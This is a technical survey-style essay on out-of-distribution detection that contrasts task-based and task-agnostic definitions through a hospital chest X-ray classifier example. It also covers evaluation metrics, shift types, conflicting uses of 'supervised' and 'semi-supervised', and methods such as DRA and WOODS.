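# Task-based and task-agnostic out-of-distribution detection

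## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what counts as out?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising inputs on which a machine-learning model's output should not be trusted. A model's accuracy on new inputs depends on their being similar to the examples it learned from. Outside the laboratory, inputs often differ from those examples, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a patient has a disease that was not in the training set. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and flags such inputs so that a person can review them or the system can fall back on a safer option.

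People who build out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors disagree about where the distribution ends. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which compares safety monitors for a system that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft, describes the definition of OOD as spanning "a continuum of interpretations". Much of this variation is in whether the model's task determines what counts as out. For example, an X-ray of a familiar disease from an unfamiliar scanner is out of distribution if the image is what matters, but not if only the diagnosis matters.

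### Classifiers, scores and error rates

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns one of $K$ classes. Suppose a hospital has a neural network that sorts chest X-rays into healthy, pneumonia and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so that $K=3$, and suppose it trained the network on films from its own archive, all from one model of scanner. The network's inner layers turn a film into features, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Its last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score $z_k$ per class, and the softmax function rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

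$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}.$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction. The three probabilities sum to one whatever the image shows, so the classifier gives even a holiday photograph a chest diagnosis, possibly with a probability of 99%.

The training distribution is the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of inputs and labels that the training set came from. It reflects everything that shaped the films and their labels, including the patients, the machine, the technicians' habits and the rule radiologists used to assign labels. Inputs drawn from this distribution are in-distribution (ID).

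Most detectors compute an OOD score $S(x)$ and compare it with a threshold $\lambda$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares about 40 methods on image classification, write the rule as

$$G(x)=\begin{cases}\text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda\\ \text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda.\end{cases}$$

A higher score means an input is more likely to be OOD, which is also the convention in the *General Information* documentation for PyTorch-OOD, a software library for OOD detection. Some papers reverse the scale. For instance, *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) thresholds the probability that an input is *in*-distribution, so a low value indicates that the input is OOD.

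At a given threshold $\lambda$, the hit rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags. Lowering $\lambda$ never reduces either rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input, counting ties as half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

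FPR95 is the error rate on one group of inputs at the threshold where the detector handles 95% of the other group correctly. Papers differ on which group is held at 95%. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD inputs are detected. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that tries to organize the field's vocabulary, treats in-distribution inputs as the positives when it introduces these metrics. Its FPR95 is therefore the share of OOD inputs accepted as in-distribution when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted.

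This can matter a great deal. Take 100 in-distribution films, of which 90 score 0.1 and 10 score 0.9, and 100 OOD films that all score 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 catches every OOD film at the price of 10 false alarms, so with OOD as the positive group the FPR95 is 10%. To let 95 of the in-distribution films pass, though, the threshold has to go above 0.9, and then every OOD film passes as well. With in-distribution as the positive group, the same detector on the same films has an FPR95 of 100%. (The AUROC is 0.90 under either convention.)

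### Two definitions

Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of all possible inputs. A task-based detector is a map

$$g:\mathcal{X}\to\{1,\dots,K,\text{OOD}\}.$$

The right answer for an input is its class, if it belongs to one of the $K$ classes, and OOD if it belongs to none of them. A task-agnostic detector is a map

$$h:\mathcal{X}\to\{\text{in},\text{out}\}.$$

Here all the training inputs form one class. The right answer is "in" for inputs of the kind that the training distribution produces and "out" for everything else. Since a distribution only assigns probabilities, somebody has to decide how improbable a film must be before it counts as out. Labels don't affect the answer, so the hospital could delete every diagnosis from its archive and the same films would count as in.

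No paper seems to have defined these two terms as a pair, so the definitions here are best treated as working ones. The ideas are fairly common under other names.

Each definition rests on an assumption about what can go wrong. The task-based definition assumes that what matters is whether an input's correct label is in the label set. If a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, and pneumonia is in the label set, the classifier should output pneumonia whichever machine took the image. If an unfamiliar machine causes the classifier to get it wrong, a correct task-based detector still won't flag the image, because its label is in the set. The task-agnostic definition assumes that any departure from the training inputs matters, because nobody has checked how the model behaves there. It also assumes, less obviously, that everything among the training inputs is fine.

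The task-agnostic map has the practical advantage of needing no classes. There is no $K$ for a network that estimates a patient's age or for an agent that learns to act by trial and error. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore treats detection for such agents as one-class classification, where the only two outcomes are in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

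### The X-ray classifier and six films

Both approaches easily handle an ordinary chest X-ray, such as one from the hospital's own scanner that shows pneumonia. The task-based approach labels it pneumonia, and the task-agnostic approach labels it in-distribution.

Now the hospital buys a second scanner with a different contrast curve and a different border around the image. A pneumonia film from this scanner still shows pneumonia, so it is in-distribution under the task-based definition. Under the task-agnostic definition it is out-of-distribution, because the archive holds no images with this contrast and border.

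A film showing tuberculosis fits none of the three classes. It is OOD under the task-based definition, and also under the task-agnostic one if the archive contained no tuberculosis. Detectors may well miss it, since tuberculosis can look a lot like pneumonia on film, but the correct output under each definition is still clear. A knee film is OOD under both definitions and should be much easier to detect.

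Suppose a film from the usual scanner shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the lung, and the classifier labels it healthy. The film belongs to a task class and comes from the training distribution, so it counts as in under both definitions. A detector that flags it has raised a false alarm, even though the radiologist might find the flag useful. Dario and colleagues use a separate term, out-of-model-scope, for inputs on which the deployed model fails, whatever distribution they came from.

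In the last case, the two answers are reversed. Suppose the archive also holds films of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), which the radiologists left unlabelled because the project covered only two diseases. If an engineer trains a task-agnostic detector on the whole archive, effusion counts as in-distribution. The task-based answer is OOD because no task class is right for effusion. The engineer could avoid this problem by training on only the labelled films, but would need to know that the archive contains unlabelled ones.

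| Film | Task-based answer | Task-agnostic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, usual scanner | pneumonia | in |
| Pneumonia, new scanner | pneumonia | out |
| Tuberculosis, absent from the archive | OOD | out |
| Knee | OOD | out |
| Pneumothorax that the classifier calls healthy | pneumothorax | in |
| Pleural effusion, in the archive without a label | OOD | in |

The task-agnostic definition counts the film from the new scanner as out but not the effusion film, and the task-based definition does the reverse. Task-agnostic detection is therefore not always the stricter of the two. When the training inputs contain things that the labels leave out, as with the effusion, a task-based detector can flag inputs that a task-agnostic detector would accept.

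The task-based column also depends on how the hospital worded its labels. If the class "healthy" had instead been "no pneumonia or pneumothorax", a tuberculosis film would have a correct label and would count as in, and strictly speaking the knee would too. A label that only records the absence of a finding is a catch-all class, and such a class can leave little or nothing that counts as out under the task-based definition.

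### Semantic and covariate shift, near and far

The literature distinguishes between covariate shift and semantic shift. Covariate shift, as in the scanner example, changes how inputs look but not their correct task labels. Semantic shift, as in the tuberculosis example, introduces inputs from classes the task does not include. Only semantic shift makes an input OOD under the task-based definition, but either kind can under the task-agnostic definition.

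Yang and colleagues formally describe covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ alone, and semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels $P(Y)$, which also changes $P(X)$. These descriptions are a little imprecise. Taken literally, they would make a bad flu season a semantic shift, because the share of chest X-rays showing pneumonia might rise from 10% to 30%, even though no X-ray would be of a new kind. They clearly mean new classes, because elsewhere they refer to inputs whose semantics lie outside the support of the label space.

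Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, divide distribution shifts more finely. Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$. Label shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x\mid y)$. Concept shift changes $p(y\mid x)$ but not $p(x)$, as would happen if the medical profession changed its definition of pneumonia. A detector that uses only X-ray films could not detect this shift, because the films would not have changed.

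Some cases are borderline, such as new attributes of known classes, which Dario and colleagues list under semantic shift. If the archive had no pneumonia patients with pacemakers, the first film of one would count as semantic shift by their definition. Under the label test, it would be covariate shift, because the correct label is still pneumonia. Task-based detection depends on settling such cases, and the label test is a clearer way to do so than judging what is "semantic".

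*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, 2020) names both shifts within a class and unseen concepts as causes of failures that produce no explicit error. When a task-based detector accepts the new scanner's films, it leaves the shift to the classifier, which may still get the diagnosis wrong.

OOD inputs are also classed as near or far by how closely they resemble the in-distribution data. A tuberculosis film, which closely resembles the archive, is near-OOD, and the knee is far-OOD. A later survey, *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), adds a fine-grained category. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane and truck, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes two near-OOD collections that also show specific objects. The far-OOD collections contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

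ImageNet's thousand classes cover far more of the visual world than CIFAR's, and no clean split by meaning was found, so the benchmark groups ImageNet's OOD collections by how well existing detectors did on them. This makes near-OOD harder more or less by construction. The CIFAR collections are grouped by content, and there far-OOD can be harder. The standard baseline treats a high maximum softmax probability as a sign that an input is in-distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, it reaches an AUROC of 0.880 on near-OOD images and 0.907 on far-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the figures are 0.803 and 0.778, so the far-OOD images were harder to detect. "Near" and "far" roughly describe content, and difficulty also depends on the detector.

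### What to flag, and what information to use

People often confuse the question of which inputs a detector should flag with the question of whether it uses task labels to find them. The first depends on which of the two definitions is used, and the second is a choice of method, so a detector can work with or without task labels under either definition.

In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) took a network that predicts a patient's sex from hand X-rays, changed the brightness of the test images, and measured how well various detectors detected the altered ones. Brightness doesn't change the patient's sex, so this is covariate shift, and the altered images should be flagged only under a task-agnostic definition. One of the detectors nonetheless used class labels. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with one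 covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scores an image by its distance to the nearest class. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the features. The method that Dua and colleagues propose ignores the labels, groups the training features into clusters, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster, averaging over several choices of the number of clusters.

The detector with labels had an average AUROC of 0.821 across brightness levels and the one without had 0.820. At double brightness the figures were 0.816 and 0.814. So labels can serve a task-agnostic goal, and in this case they hardly mattered. With only two classes, there was perhaps not much for them to add. (The series also runs down to a brightness of zero, which presumably leaves a black rectangle. A covariate shift of that size takes the label away with it, and a task-based detector would have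 good reason to object as well.)

The opposite combination is also common. Zhang and colleagues score detectors on a task-based target, and one of the better performers on CIFAR-10 is a nearest-neighbour method. It measures how far a new image's features lie from those of training images, regardless of their class. Its near-OOD AUROC is 0.906, against 0.880 for the softmax baseline.

Still, "without labels" needs a qualification in both examples, because the features come from a network that was trained on labels. The features may lack information that the task trained the network to ignore, and no distance computed on them can recover it. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) gives some evidence of this from fetal ultrasound. It trained the same kinds of model on four classification tasks and tested how well each detected images from other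 sources. When the shift was in image characteristics, models trained to recognise the scanner beat those trained on the other three tasks for almost every scoring method. Models trained to recognise the anatomical plane, clinicians' main interest, were almost never the best. A detector can therefore have a task-agnostic goal and use no labels of its own, yet still depend heavily on the task its network was trained for.

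### Where the survey and the benchmark draw the line

Yang and colleagues place OOD detection in a family of five problems. They distinguish them by the kind of shift that counts, whether the normal data have one class or several, whether the system must also classify the normal inputs, and whether there is a separate training set.

| Problem | What counts as out | What the system returns |
|---|---|---|
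| Sensory anomaly detection | covariate shift, with no change of class | normal or anomalous |
| Semantic anomaly detection, one-class novelty detection | anything outside the one normal class | normal or novel |
| Multi-class novelty detection | anything outside all $K$ classes | known or novel |
| Open-set recognition | anything outside all $K$ classes | one of $K$ classes, or unknown |
| OOD detection, as mostly practised | anything outside all $K$ classes | one of $K$ classes, or OOD |
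| Outlier detection | either kind of shift, relative to the majority of a given data set | inlier or outlier |

The table has six rows because anomaly detection takes up two. A 2024 survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, keeps the scheme.

Open-set recognition is task-based detection under an older name. Yang and colleagues say that it and OOD detection tackle the same problem, and that much of the difference between them comes from research habits. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one data set by class, while those in OOD detection use other data sets as outliers. Multi-class novelty detection flags exactly the inputs that a task-based detector flags but returns only "known" or "novel", so it should label a pneumonia film from the new scanner "known". A detector with a yes-or-no output can therefore be task-based or task-agnostic,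 depending on whether the boundary between yes and no follows the classes or the inputs.

Task-agnostic detection is closest to anomaly detection as a whole, which treats the normal data as a single group and allows deviations of either kind. RBC Borealis' tutorial *OOD detection II* comes close to the two working definitions by separating the problems according to their training data. It describes anomaly detection as starting from a clean, unlabelled training set and testing whether a new example comes from the same distribution, whereas open-set recognition starts from a training set with class labels.

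Yang and colleagues take a task-based view of OOD detection proper. For most machine-learning tasks, they write, "distribution" should mean the label distribution, and an OOD input is one whose label does not overlap with those in the training data. Another survey, Lu's *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), likewise defines the target as samples outside the training categories.

But Yang's survey adds a second definition, on which OOD inputs are those to which the model cannot generalise or is not meant to. The two definitions agree for an ordinary image classifier, because its users expect it to cope with new lighting and new styles. They differ for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where the survey says a model should predict only on samples exactly from the training distribution and reject any that deviate. Images from the hospital's new scanner would then count as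 out, so the second definition, rather than the survey's main one, applies to the X-ray case.

Zhang and colleagues try for something more exact, having noticed that existing papers, the seminal ones included, lack a mathematical definition of OOD data. Their Definition 1 calls a distribution $D_{\text{OOD}}$ out-of-distribution with respect to a reference $D_{\text{ID}}$ if for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 there is a region $D$ of input–label pairs such that

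$$\int_D p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy>\delta\qquad\text{and, for every }\varepsilon>0,\qquad\int_D p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy<\varepsilon.$$

The region $D$ is chosen before $\varepsilon$, so the second condition holds only if the reference distribution assigns $D$ zero probability. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily close to 1, the entire OOD distribution, except for a set of probability zero, must lie where the reference distribution has no probability. The paper's example is a car image compared with a data set of animals, in which a car paired with the label "car" never occurs.

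Definition 1 correctly counts tuberculosis films as OOD, even if they look just like pneumonia films, because the archive never pairs a film with the label "tuberculosis". Effusion films are also OOD, provided that the reference contains only labelled pairs. The definition works less well for the new scanner. If its border appears on every film and the old machine never produced that border, the two distributions do not overlap, so every film from the new scanner is OOD, including healthy ones. Yet the same paper counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution because their labels still belong to the task (a blurry photo of a dog still has the label "dog"). Read literally, then, Definition 1 includes much of what only a task-agnostic detector should flag, while the benchmark built on it is task-based. In practice, the benchmark counts an image as OOD if its true label is outside the task's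 label set, and this simpler rule is a better guide to interpreting its results.

Definition 1 also applies to distributions, not single inputs. If half of a day's films show tuberculosis and half are ordinary, the day's distribution is not OOD under this definition, because at most half of its probability lies outside the reference.

Definition 2 states what a detector should achieve. With $f(x)=1$ for inputs that it accepts as in-distribution and $f(x)=0$ for those it flags, the detector should minimise the open space risk

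$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int f(x)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy}{\int f(x)\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy+\int f(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy}.$$

This is the fraction of accepted inputs that are OOD, if both kinds of input are equally common. A detector that accepts 95% of ordinary films and 5% of OOD films has a risk of $0.05/(0.05+0.95)=0.05$. One that accepts 1% of ordinary films and no OOD films has a better score, a risk of zero, even though it sends 99% of ordinary films back to the radiologist. The formula doesn't penalize these false alarms, which seems to be a good reason to prefer AUROC and similar metrics. Zhang and colleagues remark that practitioners already use those metrics more often than the open space risk.

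### Other meanings of "task-agnostic"

"Task-agnostic" usually describes the range of tasks a method can be used with. In *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020) use it to mean that their detector works with any base task, whether the network classifies images or outlines the parts of a brain. The detector estimates how the network's internal features are distributed over the training images, without regard to class, so the task doesn't need to have classes. Dua and colleagues use the word in the same way and call the class-by-class Mahalanobis detector "task-specific" because it cannot be used with a network that predicts a number.

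A method that works with any task could in principle serve either definition of OOD, but in Erdil and colleagues' brain experiments the definition is task-agnostic too. They train a network to segment MRI scans from one site, Caltech, and count scans from Stanford as OOD, although both sets are T1-weighted and show the same anatomy. Their image-classification tests compare CIFAR photographs with inputs such as images of house numbers and random noise. These inputs are OOD under either definition, so these results give no reason to prefer one.

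The meaning of "task-agnostic" has shifted further in language processing. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) use it to describe the features of a pre-trained language model. They argue that further training on a particular task distorts these features. Lu's similar-sounding distinction between "training-driven" and "training-agnostic" methods concerns only whether a method may modify or retrain the model.

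Safety engineers also use the operational design domain as a reference point. This is the set of conditions under which the designers intend a system to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the car's domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but the training images barely cover it. They call both signs OOD, the first relative to the domain and the second relative to the model. Dario and colleagues use OOD only for inputs inside the domain but outside the training distribution. By their definition, the knee film violates the operating conditions and is not OOD, whereas the new scanner's films are OOD if the hospital meant the system to handle them.

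Finally, some authors tie OOD to performance. For Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, a new distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ of environments counts as OOD for a robot's control policy $\pi$ only if the expected cost of running the policy goes up:

$$C_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi)>C_{\mathcal{D}}(\pi).$$

Their drone should not raise an alarm over new colours or lighting that don't affect its flying, but should when the obstacles become denser. The detector needs to measure the drone's performance over several trials, so it can assess a run of environments but not a single image as it arrives. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), which covers models for scientific problems, uses the label "task-aware" and builds one of its comparison methods by sorting test samples into ID and OOD by whether their error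 is above or below a threshold.

"Task-driven" and "task-based" are easy to confuse, but the X-ray classifier shows how much they differ. Under the task-based definition, a pneumonia film from the new scanner is in-distribution because it shows pneumonia. Under the task-driven definition, which is based on performance, we can't tell whether the film is in-distribution until we measure whether the classifier does worse on the new scanner's films.

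## What do supervised and semi-supervised mean here?

A definition of OOD specifies which inputs a detector should flag, but a developer also needs data to train the detector. Researchers use the words "supervised", "semi-supervised" and "unsupervised" for this training in conflicting ways, so it helps to look at the data first. The hospital with the X-ray classifier might have any of five kinds of data.

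| Data | Detectors it can train | Cost of collection | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs with class labels | scores computed from a classifier's outputs or features, plus any detector that ignores labels | experts label every input, though anyone with a classifier has already paid for this | the labels are right and the inputs clean |
| ID inputs without class labels | density estimates, one-class models and other task-agnostic detectors | low, apart from keeping outliers out | the data are clean and cover normal variation |
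| ID data plus labelled outliers | classifiers with an added OOD class, outlier exposure, two-way ID/OOD classifiers | somebody finds outliers and removes any overlap with the ID data | the outliers represent those that will arrive later |
| ID data plus a few labelled outliers | one-class models that also learn to reject the known outliers | often low, since routine work turns up a few | the few known outliers do not mislead the detector about the rest |
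| ID data plus an unlabelled mixture from deployment | detectors that contrast the mixture with the ID data | close to nothing once the system is running | the mixture resembles later deployment |

Outliers or a mixture can accompany ID data with or without class labels, but a detector that also names the class needs the labels.

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, say that collecting outliers is labour-intensive, while collecting deployment data takes almost no effort. But the hospital has to run its classifier without the new detector until enough films have come in. The few labelled outliers can be defects found in random quality inspections or lesions that radiologists confirm during daily screening, as Ding, Pang and Shen note in *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*.

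ID data is "clean" if it contains no OOD inputs, so whether a dataset is clean depends on the definition of OOD. The archive's unlabelled pleural effusion films contaminate the training set of a task-based detector but are ordinary data for a task-agnostic one. Wrong class labels also make detection worse. Hodge and colleagues report that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained 20 detection algorithms on unreliable labels and found a clear drop in overall performance. Many of the algorithms could not separate misclassified ID inputs from OOD ones.

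### Conflicting names

In anomaly detection, "supervised" and "semi-supervised" usually describe which "normal" and "anomalous" labels a method uses. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), lists the shortage of labelled data among the field's main difficulties and distinguishes three modes, which the online notes *Anomaly Detection Survey* restate. Supervised training uses labelled examples of both normal and anomalous inputs, semi-supervised training uses labelled normal examples only, and unsupervised methods use no labels. A model trained on films that somebody has certified as normal is semi-supervised in this sense, though Ding and colleagues call the same training unsupervised.

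The terms are even less consistent when the training set includes a few known anomalies. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, note that "semi-supervised" already had two meanings. They adopt the broader one, in which the training set combines mostly normal unlabelled data with a few labelled examples, some normal and some anomalous. *Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection with Few Positive Samples* (2022) describes training on normal data alone as the traditional sense of "semi-supervised", and also uses "weakly-supervised" for training with a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled inputs. Ding and colleagues prefer "supervised", with "or semi-supervised" in brackets.

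Katz-Samuels and colleagues add two more uses of "semi-supervised". They describe semi-supervised anomaly detection as having a clean set of outliers, and they classify outlier exposure as an example. They also build on Blanchard and colleagues' "semi-supervised novelty detection", which combines ID data with an unlabelled mixture.

Using the name "semi-supervised" for different settings can distort comparisons. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) includes Ruff and colleagues' Deep SAD among its semi-supervised competitors. Deep SAD is designed to use labelled anomalies, but the experiments provided none, and the paper attributes the method's poor results to this.

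OOD detection adds another ambiguity, because a label may name a task class or mark an input as OOD. Cui and Wang (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection Based on Deep Learning*, call a method supervised if all of its training data is labelled, semi-supervised if part of it is, and unsupervised if none is. They count softmax-based detectors as supervised based on class labels alone. Their main semi-supervised example is an autoencoder (a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it) trained only on ID data, although it is not obvious how such a training set is partly labelled.

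Hodge and colleagues call detection supervised when every training example is labelled "ID" or "OOD". They call it semi-supervised when only a few examples have these labels, or when the label is implicit because the training data are all ID or all OOD. The softmax baseline should be semi-supervised by this definition, since its classifier trains only on ID inputs, but they list it as supervised.

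*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* avoids the problem by sorting methods according to whether OOD data are available and, if not, whether the ID data have class labels. When comparing detectors, it is most useful to know whether training included examples labelled as OOD. A set-up with many such examples is supervised. A set-up with only ID data, or with ID data plus unlabelled inputs or a few labelled outliers, is semi-supervised. The boundary between the two is imprecise because there is no agreed limit on how many outliers count as "a few".

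### Either definition, either set-up

Task-based detectors naturally suit supervised data, because a classifier with an added OOD class needs examples of that class, while task-agnostic detectors suit semi-supervised data because a model of the archive can be trained on the archive alone. This pairing depends partly on what "supervised" means. Nearly every detector built on a classifier is supervised if the term refers to class labels, but if it refers to OOD labels, both task-based and task-agnostic detectors can be either supervised or semi-supervised.

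To build a supervised task-based detector, the hospital could collect knee and tuberculosis films, label them OOD, and train a network with four outputs instead of three. The softmax baseline is task-based and semi-supervised, since its classifier is trained on the three chest classes without any outliers. An autoencoder trained on the archive is task-agnostic and semi-supervised. It should reconstruct familiar films well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as an OOD score. Cui and Wang remark that such methods do not take the original task into account.

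Supervised task-agnostic detection is probably the rarest combination. The hospital could label films from its old scanner "in" and films from the new scanner "out", whatever disease they show, and train an ordinary two-way classifier. This fits Hodge and colleagues' definition of supervised detection. Such a classifier might learn to detect only the new scanner's border, and it would then label films from a third machine without that border "in".

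In a supervised set-up, the person who labels the outliers also defines OOD. If the labelled outliers include pneumonia films from the new scanner, even a network with four outputs learns to reject some films that a task-based detector should diagnose. With ID data alone there are no such labels, and what the detector responds to depends on the choice of features and score.

### A few labelled outliers

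A few labelled outliers can help a detector recognise similar ones but make it worse at recognising other kinds. Ding and colleagues study this problem under the name open-set supervised anomaly detection. The training set has $N$ normal examples and $M$ labelled anomalies, with $M$ much smaller than $N$, and the anomalies come from only some of the possible anomaly classes. The detector must give higher scores to anomalies of every class, including those it has never seen. In leather inspection, for instance, the known defects might be colour stains, while later defects include folds and cuts, which look different.

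One comparison tested DevNet, which trains on normal images and ten labelled anomalies, against KDAD, which trains on normal images only. DevNet was better than KDAD at detecting the kinds of defect it had seen in training. On images of tiles, it was worse at detecting unseen kinds, so the labelled anomalies had made it less useful against new defects.

Their method, DRA, is designed to keep the benefit without this drawback by training several outputs on top of shared features. One output learns from the known anomalies. Another learns from artificial anomalies, made by cutting and pasting patches of normal images or, for medical data, taken from an unrelated collection. A third scores an image by how its features differ from the average features of five normal reference images. DRA adds these three scores and subtracts a fourth, which measures normality. Ding and colleagues report that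 DRA substantially outperformed five competing methods across nine data sets from industry, medicine and Mars exploration.

The variety of the outliers matters as well as their number. *Anomaly detection with semi-supervised classification based on risk estimators* (2023) tested Deep SAD on anomalies drawn from up to nine classes, whereas Ruff and colleagues had used one class at a time. Deep SAD did worse than Ruff and colleagues had reported, although it was still the best method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

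### Learning from deployment with WOODS

Katz-Samuels and colleagues' method, WOODS (Wild OOD detection sans-Supervision), uses unlabelled inputs that a classifier meets after deployment. They model these "wild" inputs as a mixture,

$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)P_{\text{in}}+\pi P_{\text{out}},$$

where $\pi$ is the unknown share of OOD inputs. Ideally, the hospital would minimise the share of OOD films that the detector accepts, subject to two limits: the false-alarm rate stays at or below $\alpha$, and the classifier's error at or below $\tau$. But nobody has labelled the OOD films, so the hospital cannot measure how many get through. WOODS therefore minimises the share of *all* wild films that the detector accepts, under the same limits.

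If 1,000 films arrive, 100 of them OOD, and $\alpha$ is 5%, the detector may wrongly flag 45 of the 900 ordinary films. If it also flags all 100 OOD films, it accepts 855. If it flags only 5 of the OOD films, it accepts 950. Once it has reached the limit of 45 false alarms, it can accept fewer films only by flagging more of the OOD ones, which is why the unlabelled mixture can replace clean outliers.

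Training starts from the deployed classifier. From its logits $z_k$, WOODS computes the energy

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k},$$

which is low when at least one logit is large. The detector accepts an input with negative energy and flags one with positive energy. Since a count of flagged films jumps as the network changes, and gradient-based training needs something smooth, WOODS replaces each yes-or-no decision with

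$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-aE(x)}},$$

which is near 0 for clearly accepted inputs and near 1 for clearly flagged ones. The network learns the slope $a$ along with its other parameters. (The paper writes the slope as $w=-a$, so its $w$ has to be negative for the formulas to work.) With $m$ wild films $\tilde{x}_i$ and $n$ labelled ID films $x_j$, the training problem is

$$\min\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1-s(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s(x_j)\le\alpha,\qquad\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(x_j,y_j)\le\tau,$$

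where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss.

At each step the algorithm takes one batch of wild films and one of labelled films, adds penalty terms for the two limits to the loss, and adjusts the network to reduce the total. At the end of each training epoch it updates the weights on the limits, and it strengthens a penalty if the network exceeds that limit by more than 0.05. In the experiments $\alpha$ is also 0.05, so the algorithm strengthens the false-alarm penalty only when the smoothed false-alarm rate is above 10%. The limit $\tau$ is twice the loss of the original classifier.

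Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested WOODS by simulating deployment. They used half of CIFAR-100's training images as labelled ID data and mixed the other half with outliers, at $\pi=0.1$. In one set of runs, these outliers were the same kind as those in the test, such as SVHN's photographs of house numbers. In another, they came from a general collection, 300K Random Images. The table gives the FPR95, here the percentage of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

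| Detector | Outliers in the mixture | SVHN | Mean over five OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | no mixture | 85.8 | 72.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | no mixture | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| WOODS | general collection | 71.7 | 54.3 |
| WOODS | same kind as in the test | 0.5 | 11.5 |

The near-perfect result on SVHN depends on house numbers being in the mixture. Without them, WOODS did worse on SVHN than a Mahalanobis detector that used no wild data. The runs with matching outliers also trained for 100 epochs instead of 50, which may explain a little of the gap. The mismatch raised the error much less when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. There, the error on SVHN rose only from 0.2% to 5.7%, compared with 35.6% for the energy score without a mixture.

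WOODS copes better than outlier exposure with ID images among the supposed outliers. When 5% of the mixture was OOD, and both training and test outliers came from the general collection, WOODS had an FPR95 of 62.5% and outlier exposure 75.3%. When the "mixture" was pure outliers, WOODS had 45.6% and outlier exposure 44.3%. Rare outliers also make the problem harder in theory. For two-class tasks, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound on how far WOODS falls short of the best achievable detection. The bound's error term grows as $1/\pi$, so it is 20 times as large at 5% outliers as at 100%. They acknowledge that the bound may not be informative for deep networks, which are flexible enough to fit random labels, and they rely on several features of the training to limit that flexibility.

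The experiments also involved some supervision, because the researchers used known outliers to choose settings. An appendix describes how to choose the settings from the mixture instead.

A real deployment mixture raises another problem for task-based detection. It would include films from the new scanner, and WOODS would learn to flag them along with tuberculosis, since both differ from the labelled archive. If a flu season made pneumonia more common in the mixture than in the archive, WOODS could also accept fewer wild films by flagging pneumonia, up to its limit on false alarms.

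*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a successor, SCONE, which models the mixture as ordinary inputs, inputs with covariate shift and inputs with semantic shift. A task-based detector needs this distinction. The same work presents SAL (2024) as the first formal study of when and how unlabelled data improve OOD detection.

Two methods from 2025 keep the simpler two-part mixture. *Medix* uses robust statistics of gradients to pick out likely outliers from the mixture, then trains on them. The gradients describe how each input would change the network in training. *LoD* deliberately gives the wild data noisy labels and looks for OOD inputs using differences in loss.

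*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applied WOODS to plant disease classification and called WOODS's assumption about training data the most realistic of any method in the study. However, the wild data were an artificial mix of held-out plant images and general photographs from ImageNet-O. The study treated a detector with access to labelled OOD data as an approximate upper bound and left it out of the comparison.

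## What would an ideal detector compute?

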